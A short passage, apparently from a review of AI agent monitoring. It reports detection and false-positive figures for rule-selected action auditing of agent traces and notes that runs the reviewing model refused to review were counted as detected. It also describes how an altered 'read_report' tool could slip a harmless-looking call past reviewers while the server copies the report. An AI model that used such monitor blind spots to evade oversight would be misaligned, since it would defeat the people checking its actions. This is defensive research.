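Reviewing every action with a model also costs money. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) used rules to choose which actions a model should review. Reviewing every action caught 81.5% of unsafe runs and flagged 11.8% of safe ones. Reviewing only the selected actions caught 72.8% of unsafe runs, flagged 5.9% of safe ones and used 69% fewer tokens. The 5.9% false positive rate is uncertain because the same rules flagged 24.2% of safe runs in an earlier validation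 set. The detection figures also count runs the model refused to review as detected, and most of those runs were malicious. Two of the misses occurred because the records identified a browser click only by a number, so the rules had no information about what the agent had clicked.

Liu and colleagues assume that the tools' code is honest, and Shavit trusts the tool catalogue. A reviewer relying on either assumption would approve a normal call to the altered `read_report`, because the call itself is harmless. The server would then copy the report.
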